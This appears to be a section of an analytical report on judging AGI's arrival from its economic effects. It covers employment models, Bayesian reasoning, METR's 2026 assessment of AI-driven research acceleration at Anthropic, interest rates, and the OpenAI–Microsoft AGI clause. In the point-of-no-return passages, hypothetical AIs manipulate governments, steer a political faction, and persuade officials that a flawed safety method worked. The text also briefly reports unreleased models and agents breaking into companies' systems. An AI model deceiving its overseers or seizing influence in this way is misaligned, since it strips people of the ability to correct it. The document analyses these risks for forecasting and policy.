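L is the firm's competence, the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, so a weakness in either holds the firm back. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the burden of coordinating more people, and c measures how well they coordinate. When c is below 1, output per worker is highest at a firm size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. Better skills raise output at every size without changing the best size, while better coordination increases the best size.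 Once c passes 1, a larger firm is always more productive, so one giant firm can take over any market big enough to absorb its output.

Imas and colleagues then add AI that anyone can copy for the price of the computing power. They compare four levels of ability in an economy with one very large market and one small one:

| AI | Skills | Coordination | Effect on people in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
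| Minimal AGI | Average person's | Average person's | All 14 keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
| Supercompetent | Better than anyone's | Average person's | Specialists move to the small market, and coordinators work with AI and earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative | No better than the best person's | Above 1 | One AI firm supplies the large market; specialists keep jobs in the small one, and some coordinators lose theirs |
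| Superintelligence | Better than anyone's | Above 1 | Specialists still have jobs in the small market, and coordinators have none |

An observer who watched only the coders' and writers' employment would see no change in any of these cases, and so would miss even superintelligence. Imas and colleagues stress that this result holds only near the threshold, not for AI that keeps improving. Wages change immediately, because copies of the AI add to supply and push prices down. In a note on the project, Imas says AI's impact will probably show up in wages before it shows up in employment or market structure.

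Another version of the example shows how suddenly employment can change. People can now earn 1 outside these firms, which is also the cost of running one copy of the AI. The AI scores 4 at both coding and writing, while a balanced human team averages 5. When the AI's coordination is 0.80, the formula gives 12.2 units per copy, against 13.8 per person in the human team, and all twelve specialists have work. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, the AI firms match and then undercut the human firms, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero, although the AI's output per copy has risen by only about 13%. A sudden effect is therefore poor evidence of a sudden advance in ability, and the winning AI is still worse than the human team at both tasks.

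The example has only 14 workers, and Imas and colleagues call its formula a little "ad hoc" and say its scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They do have evidence that coordination was a real weakness, including a study in which systems made of several language models failed at 41–87% of tasks, partly because they lost information in handoffs. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. The example also adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Its firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable, so AI as able as the average person could leave employment unchanged even without delays in adoption.

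Coordination between models may improve without any change in the models. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually develop specialised roles. The researchers see it as support for the idea that better rules can make a group of models more capable. If such rules spread quickly, observers could see a large economic effect in a year when no individual model had improved.

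### Capable systems that nobody outside can use

A system can exist for a long time without reaching the economy if its developer doesn't release it. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside and around Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

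Governments can interrupt the chain at the same point. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 days after its release. Nobody could have judged the model's abilities from foreign customers' use of it during that period.

Mills reports that the internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. That is a higher standard than AGI, so her account leaves open whether any of them was AGI. If one was, growth and employment figures could not have shown it, because hardly anyone had been able to use it.

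Withheld models can still have visible effects. Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in at Hugging Face, both the work of unreleased models. Some people she spoke to would like companies to keep such models internal and sell products made with them. A company might then sell a new battery material without saying whether its chemists or its model had designed it. Outsiders would see the effect but have no access to the system they were trying to judge.

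A high running cost, like secrecy, can keep a capable system from having observable effects. In Imas and colleagues' example, a firm of seven copies of minimal AGI makes about 4.9 units per copy, worth about 1.5 at the original price of 0.3 per unit. Firms use the AI because a copy costs only 1 to run. If it cost 2, nobody would run it, and wages, prices and employment would be the same as if it had never been invented. An expensive system might still be worth using where one success is very valuable, such as on a famous theorem or a military problem, so its few effects would appear there.

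### Large effects without a general system

False positives can arise when many narrow systems together do what no single one of them could. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which different systems perform different kinds of task, including developing new services. Together they could transform the economy without anyone building a single machine that could do everything.

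A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, the harmonic mean of the two scores, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Two narrow programs with the same scores would gain just as much from working together, and an observer who saw only their combined output might think one versatile system had produced it.

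In a 2018 survey at AI conferences by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts expected AI systems to be able to do most paid work collectively several years before any single system could. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and even odds that one broadly capable system would be able to within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

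Developers have since concentrated on general-purpose language models, which makes a purely narrow route less likely than it looked in 2018. But the products built from these models could still be narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that making AI useful will require separate work in each field. If a hundred companies each spend years adapting the same model to a different profession, the combined effect could be huge, but the model might still fail at a profession that nobody had adapted it to.

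Someone could reply that the whole collection of services is one general system. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) suggests that advanced abilities may emerge from groups of agents with different skills. A fair test would be to give the collection a kind of work that none of its parts was built for. Calling the collection general would be reasonable if it could develop the missing service without human engineers, but if people had to build that service, the collection would be a set of good tools.

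A single system could also cause very fast growth before it was general. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If other countries grew as fast, growth would pass Nadella's 10% threshold while people were still doing more than half of the cognitive work. Nobody could infer from the growth rate whether AI was able to do the rest.

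### How much should an observation change our minds?

Bayes' theorem combines these possibilities using three numbers: the probability, before we look at the evidence, that AGI exists; the probability of seeing the effect if AGI exists; and the probability of seeing it if AGI does not exist. All the numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

Suppose we start with a 30% probability that AGI exists. A very large effect, such as world growth of 20%, has a 15% probability within the next few years if AGI exists, because the developer may withhold the system and firms may be slow to use it. It has a 1% probability if AGI does not exist, because narrow systems might cause it. A much weaker sign, such as a modest rise in productivity, has a probability of 60% with AGI and 40% without. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match these numbers, 300 with AGI and 700 without:

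| What we observe | Worlds with AGI | Worlds without AGI | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large effect | 45 | 7 | 87% |
| No large effect | 255 | 693 | 27% |
| The weak sign | 180 | 280 | 39% |
| No weak sign | 120 | 420 | 22% |

Seeing the large effect raises the probability of AGI from 30% to about 87%, since 45 of the 52 worlds that contain the effect also contain AGI. Not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 27%, because the effect was unlikely even if AGI existed. Seeing the weak sign raises the probability to just 39%, but not seeing it is stronger evidence against AGI than not seeing the large effect, because we would expect the weak sign if AGI existed.

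The absence of a large effect becomes more informative as time passes. Suppose the effect has an 80% chance of appearing within 30 years if AGI has existed throughout, and a 5% chance if it has not. If the effect never appeared in that time, a 30% initial probability that AGI existed would fall to about 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hindsight helps, but the evidence accumulates gradually, so people can revise their estimates every year.

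The result for the large effect depends heavily on the probability of a false positive. If narrow systems or other causes had a 5% chance of producing the effect instead of 1%, 35 worlds without AGI would contain it, and seeing it would raise the probability of AGI only to 56%. Nobody can estimate the false positive rate from past cases, because the world economy has never grown by 20% in a year.

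The probability of the effect if AGI exists is just as uncertain. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is 15% although AI does less than half of cognitive work. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Those economists disagreed far more about AI's economic effects than about AI progress. Two people who start with the same prior probability of AGI and see the same growth can therefore reach very different conclusions about AGI.

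### Signs that share a cause

Many weak signs can add up to stronger evidence. If three signs each have a 60% chance of appearing when AGI has arrived and a 40% chance when it hasn't, and are otherwise unrelated, seeing all three raises the probability that AGI has arrived from 30% to 59%.

That calculation is wrong if the signs come from the same source, because multiplying the three together counts that source three times. Suppose the signs are faster GDP growth, rising share prices and higher demand for electricity, and that a boom in data centre construction always produces all of them. The boom has a 60% probability with AGI and 40% without. Someone who sees all three signs has learned only that there is a boom, so the probability of AGI is 39%.

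Signs in the real economy usually overlap only in part, so we should ask how probable the second sign is given the first. If growth has risen, for example, share prices might be up in 90% of cases with AGI and 80% of cases without it. Seeing both signs would then put the probability of AGI at 42%, compared with 49% if the signs were unrelated.

This problem affected much of the evidence in 2026, because the AI boom was raising growth, investment and share prices together. Belief in AGI can also be a shared cause. It can lead investors to buy shares, companies to stop hiring and politicians to propose laws without any change in what AI can do.

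Evidence from different parts of the chain is less likely to overlap in this way. An investment boom could raise both GDP and electricity demand, but it would not make an AI system pass a blind trial in a hundred accounting firms. If output per accountant also rose in those firms but stayed flat in similar firms without the system, the boom could not easily explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

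## Would the effects appear early enough to act on?

An effect may be excellent evidence of AGI but appear too late to help a government prevent a disaster. A historian deciding when AGI arrived can wait decades for growth statistics, but the government would have to act sooner.

### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people worried about the dangers of AI should not wait for economic growth to speed up. He thinks they should care about the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before an AI takes control of anything. If a company releases a dangerous system that nobody can recall, the point may pass on the day of the release, even if the damage takes years. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually rather than in a single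 day.

Faster growth and the point of no return would each require AI to have certain abilities, and each would follow those abilities after a delay. Since the abilities and the delays may differ, Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the two effects to arrive together.

Suppose that in 2030 developers build AI that could greatly accelerate the economy, but companies need six years to design products and build factories and robots, so growth doesn't rise until 2036. In 2032 developers build a different AI that is good at manipulating governments, and it takes a year to succeed. The point of no return comes in 2033, three years before the growth statistics change, even though the economically useful AI was built first.

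Kokotajlo sketches several ways this could happen. In one, a very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run becomes the real power behind a political faction. A government or a large company could afford one copy, at $365 million a year. A million copies would cost $365 trillion, about three times the world's annual output, so an AI at that price would be too expensive to do the ordinary work that would raise growth. The AI might not even have to seize power if its developers had used a faulty safety method, because it could just persuade officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid.

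In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves, as in a cold war. The technology could accelerate the world economy, but nobody can buy it, so growth stays normal while the military balance changes.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not rise sharply until around 1850. Anyone in the Americas who had waited for faster world growth as a warning of European conquest would have been far too late. The conquest of Mexico also took Hernán Cortés only two years.

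He doesn't claim any of this is conclusive. He thinks the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy with European conquest, because it is unclear what in that history would correspond to an AI with the wrong goals.

### Would growth come first after all?

One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe happens. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks before growth accelerated. If that share were 30%, those tasks might well include enough to cause a point of no return. Calculations of how bottlenecks limit growth support him, since AI could automate half the economy and still add only a few percentage points to annual growth.

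Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Kokotajlo was criticising, still expected growth to accelerate first. His main reason, according to a later note by Kokotajlo on the forum version of his essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, was that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they will have time to put each generation to use before a substantially better one arrives. This is plausible for software, which a company can send to millions of customers in a day, but less so for drugs or power stations.

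Christiano also objected to the historical case, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. One good reason to doubt the case is that growth may already have been unusual by 1700. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles an economy in 500 years. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased more than 4,000-fold, whereas rough estimates put the increase at about 50-fold. A careful observer in 1700 might therefore have noticed that something had changed, but only after Europeans had made many of their conquests.

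Government restrictions could delay growth further. Kokotajlo's note mentions a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which regulation stops AI from transforming the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes a similar point about housing and medicine, and asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have shown the change, although GDP did not.

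Kokotajlo's critics can fairly reply that GDP is at least concrete. The point of no return would be even harder to observe than AGI, because people might still believe they could change course. Kokotajlo accepts a less precise measure because he thinks GDP measures the wrong thing. He would judge how gradual the transition was by asking whether smaller failures gave people a chance to learn, the AI systems were diverse, people were alarmed, many developers were competing, and the world had become strange in other ways.

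Several of these signs were present in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, legislators proposed bans, and an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Growth in the United States was strong too, but much of it came from building data centres. These events show that people could see important changes in AI without waiting for it to transform the growth statistics, though they don't show that a point of no return was near.

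### The speed of AI research

AI companies can use a new model before anyone else, so faster AI research should be one of the earliest effects of capable AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure this effect.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the scores included those of unreleased models, which the team could not try and did not ask to try.

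Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a great deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
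|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising) |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

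METR also tried to establish how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

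#### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling how fast people work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the training methods use that compute. Suppose that in a normal year growth in compute contributes 40% of the progress and better methods contribute 60%. If total progress doubles and compute still contributes 40% of the old rate, better methods must contribute 160% of it. Methods must then improve about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is within Cotra's range of two to three times.

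Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. For methods to improve 2.7 times as fast without extra compute, labour would have to be about seven times (2.7²) as productive. Her range for this step is four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

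In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly confirms it. Employees answered by choosing an emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, it noted that its own research had found people bad at answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company how it had worded a survey of this kind and how long people had spent answering.

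Code is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of the extra code may support experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain ideas because each took a day or two to implement.

#### Choosing the right experiments

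If AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, choosing the right experiments matters more, because compute to run them remains scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result.

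Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If the best human attempt needed 230 hours on a chip, Opus 5.5 would need about 100 to get an equally good result. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would increase sixteenfold in a year, though a trend measured over less than a year may not last.

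In Cotra's simple model, making experimental compute 2.3 times as useful would make methods improve about 1.5 times as fast (the square root of 2.3), even if nobody worked any faster. A laboratory would gain less if its own researchers were better than the recruited experts, or if its research problems were unlike the eight tasks.

TasteVal measures ability in a controlled setting, so it is not an effect in the sense used here. It complements METR's assessment by testing a possible cause of the acceleration. If models were bad at choosing experiments, it would be harder to believe that they caused much of the acceleration.

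Neither result establishes that AGI has arrived. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this. A system could also speed up AI research enormously and still be poor at management or teaching, so using faster AI research as a test for AGI risks a false positive. The speedup may still be a good warning, because a laboratory that improves its models twice as fast will reach any dangerous ability sooner.

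### Who can see the acceleration?

People outside the laboratories could easily have missed this effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration clear. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a smaller effect, predicting that AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

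METR saw the internal evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

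Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because if the details would help competitors speed up, publishing them could cause the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions mean readers cannot check some of the most important conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this largely on trust, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

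The company also influenced what METR could examine. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

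Faster research is therefore also hard to check, but for a different reason than a certificate of AGI, where the examiner doesn't know how the system would do on untested tasks. A few people can measure the effect on research reasonably well, but everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. Wider access would help with this, but more theory would not help much. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic.

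#### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already made faster research a warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe *or expect* overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than something like faster growth in compute.

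Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

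Nobody could measure the speed of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's main confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. Readers who learned only that the speed-up was "not yet" two might have thought there was time left, when "about two" would have let them know that the warning might already apply.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, four days after her post, the company announced that it had, but on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its filing with the American securities regulator, in which Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, and not on the behaviour of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its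 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Including expectations lets the company act before the acceleration has fully happened. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, since it depends on the company's forecasts as well as its data. A company could also announce an expectation prematurely to impress investors, or delay doing so to avoid restrictions on its work.

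### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates are public, so anyone can watch them without a laboratory's permission. They might give an even earlier warning than faster research would, because investors can respond now to changes they expect many years in the future.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using them in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a standard model named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, it depends on three things:

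real interest rate = impatience + growth × aversion to uneven consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending the same amount later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have little reason to save for then, and some will want to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest rates.

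Suppose impatience is 1% a year, expected growth is 2% and aversion is 1. The real interest rate is 1% + 2% × 1 = 3%. Now suppose everyone becomes certain that growth will be 2% for 15 years and 10% for the next 15. Average growth over the 30 years is 6%, so the 30-year rate rises to 7%.

Interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who think that AI may kill everyone have less reason to save for a future they might not see. If they put the chance at 50% over 30 years, with the risk spread evenly, they would discount the future by about 2.3 percentage points more per year. Share prices are harder to interpret, because higher future profits push them up while higher interest rates and the risk of disaster push them down.

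When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their paper, the American government was paying only about 1.5% after inflation on 30-year bonds. They concluded that investors did not think transformative AI was very likely within 30 years. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

#### How much would a smaller chance matter?

This evidence is a good reason to doubt that investors were certain of a boom, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they thought one possible. In the example, a bond that pays $100 after 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth stays at 2%, and $12 if everyone knows the boom is coming. If the boom has a 20% chance, the bond is worth 80% of $41 plus 20% of $12, or about $35, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.5%.

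| Probability of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond is valuable insurance in case the boom doesn't happen. An increase of half a percentage point would be very hard to attribute to AI. The real yield on American 30-year bonds rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and the middle of 2025, to around 2.5%. Heavy government borrowing could explain such a rise, and so could borrowing to build data centres, which can push rates up even if nobody expects AGI.

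In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining how American bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors either expected less consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, had become less likely.

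This is evidence that investors' belief in transformative AI wasn't growing at that time, but it doesn't show that they had ruled it out. Prices move when news differs from what people expected. If investors had expected a better model than the one released, yields could have fallen even though investors still thought transformative AI was likely. There were also few major releases, and other economic news could have affected yields in the same weeks.

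Interest rates reflect investors' beliefs, and investors did not have the internal evidence that METR saw. If a laboratory secretly built AGI, long-term interest rates might not change until the news came out. A persuasive but mistaken prediction could also raise them without any advance in AI. Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than GDP to the events he cares about, but that measure also depends on investors' beliefs.

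### How early and how certain?

The best sign depends on the decision someone has to make. Suppose a company could spend $50 million on extra security that would prevent a $5 billion loss if its new model turned out to be dangerous. The security is worth buying as long as the probability of danger is above 1%, so the company can reasonably act on a sign that is wrong nine times out of ten. If the security cost $2 billion, the probability would have to exceed 40%, and the company would need much better evidence.

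A historian, by contrast, gains nothing by rushing to announce the arrival of AGI, and announcing it too early would be a mistake. It makes sense to wait until productivity, employment and growth have all changed, and until people have tested the systems responsible on many kinds of work.

A government can pay unemployment benefits after people lose their jobs, without knowing whether AGI was the cause. Training more nurses to meet a change in demand takes years, so officials have to act on forecasts or on early changes in hiring. If the forecasts are too high, some nurses may struggle to find work, but the government can reduce the number of training places the following year.

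The hardest decisions are about measures that are expensive, slow to carry out and useless after a point of no return. These measures need strong evidence and an early start, but the available signs are rarely both strong and early. Governments can ease this problem by doing the slow, cheap parts first. They could train inspectors and agree on access to laboratories before they know whether they will ever need to halt a training run.

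This preparation matters more when progress accelerates. If progress becomes twice as fast, a sign that would have come 12 months before a dangerous ability comes only six months before it. If a response takes nine months to organise, officials who wait for the sign will be three months late.

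## Can a criterion of this kind be written into a contract, a forecast or a law?

Anyone who wants to decide in advance how to respond to AGI has to write down what will count as its arrival. OpenAI and Microsoft did this in a contract, forecasters do it when they set questions about AGI, and legislators have begun to do it in bills. Loose wording does more harm in a contract or a law than in conversation, because somebody gains from each way of reading it.

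### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would help pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' later statements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was the phrase in OpenAI's charter about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which a court would have struggled to apply. According to public reporting cited by Aguilera Briones, OpenAI would make the initial decision about whether it had AGI, so it could announce that its own obligations to Microsoft had ended.

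The two companies agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, according to a report by The Information that Willison quotes. The report was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which put those profits at about $100 billion.

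In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process remained the same. Two months later they signed new terms, and OpenAI (2026) described the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
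|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |

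Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The Decoder agrees in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and cites a report that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The companies haven't published their reasons, but they may have dropped the clause during this dispute without deciding that AGI was impossible to judge.

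Calendar dates are easier to apply than the original clause. Both companies can plan for payments to stop in 2030 without needing a theory of intelligence. But the original clause was meant to change who controlled the technology if it became extraordinarily powerful, and a fixed date cannot do that. If OpenAI builds such a system in 2028, Microsoft's licence will cover it for four more years.

The change also made OpenAI's launch of Astra in September 2026 much less consequential. Under the previous terms, the panel would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI, and the revenue share would have depended on its verdict. By September, Greg Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without any financial loss to Microsoft.

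### Would $100 billion in profit have shown anything?

The reported wording of the profit threshold required only systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, which is a potential effect rather than an actual one that an accountant could check. OpenAI could have claimed this ability before earning the money, and if Microsoft had denied it, the dispute would have been about a sales forecast.

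Even if they had agreed to count only profits already earned, a narrow product could have met the threshold. Alphabet, the owner of Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly by selling advertisements. An AI system that only chose which advertisement to show each person could in principle earn as much, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Competition could also keep a general system from ever meeting the $100 billion profit threshold. Suppose a system can do any office job, customers would pay up to $1 trillion a year for its work, and it costs $200 billion a year to run. A company that was the only seller could earn as much as $800 billion a year and would pass $100 billion in less than seven weeks. But if four companies had equally good systems and undercut one another until prices were 1% above cost, customers would pay $202 billion a year in total and each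 company would make a profit of $0.5 billion. Each would then need 200 years to reach $100 billion, although the systems would be doing the same work. Nearly all the benefit would go to the customers, who would get $1 trillion worth of work for $202 billion.

The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a repayment condition, because it was roughly the sum of the caps OpenAI had placed on its early investors' profits. It is reasonable to end investors' rights once they have received everything they were promised, and the parties could have written that clause without mentioning AGI. Calling the threshold a definition of AGI gave the impression that it measured the technology.

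### One body of evidence, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones has designed a procedure for checking whether a definition is fit to settle disputes of this kind. It is called DAF-AGI, for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, and rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Operationalizability: could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
- Generality: does it require breadth across fields that somebody fixed in advance, or success under unfamiliar conditions?
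- Autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- Reference standard: with whom or what does it compare the system?
- Stability: will the same rule lead to comparable verdicts in later years?

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check the verdict or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. The audit gives no score, since a company with an interest in the outcome can still write a good definition.

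OpenAI's charter definition gets a "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it compares AI systems with humans but doesn't specify which occupations count or how much supervision the system may have.

Aguilera Briones then applies several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

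| What the definition measures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Replacement of human work | Undetermined without evidence of broad labour substitution |
| Position on Google DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", below the level that matches most ideas of AGI |
| Profile of human mental abilities | Not AGI, because of severe gaps such as long-term memory |
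| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not AGI, with a best competition score of 24% on puzzles that people find easy |

A sixth position, which rejects any single definition of AGI, gives no verdict at all.

The economic verdict is "undetermined" only if AGI is defined by the effect machines could have. If the definition required machines to be *actually* doing most valuable work, the verdict would have been no, because they were not. A contract that did not specify which definition applied would risk a lawsuit even if both sides agreed on every statistic.

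Some of the verdicts are also out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all the games in a later benchmark from the same series as those puzzles, at least in one test setup. New evidence can therefore change the verdict under a fixed definition, but it can't determine which definition to use.

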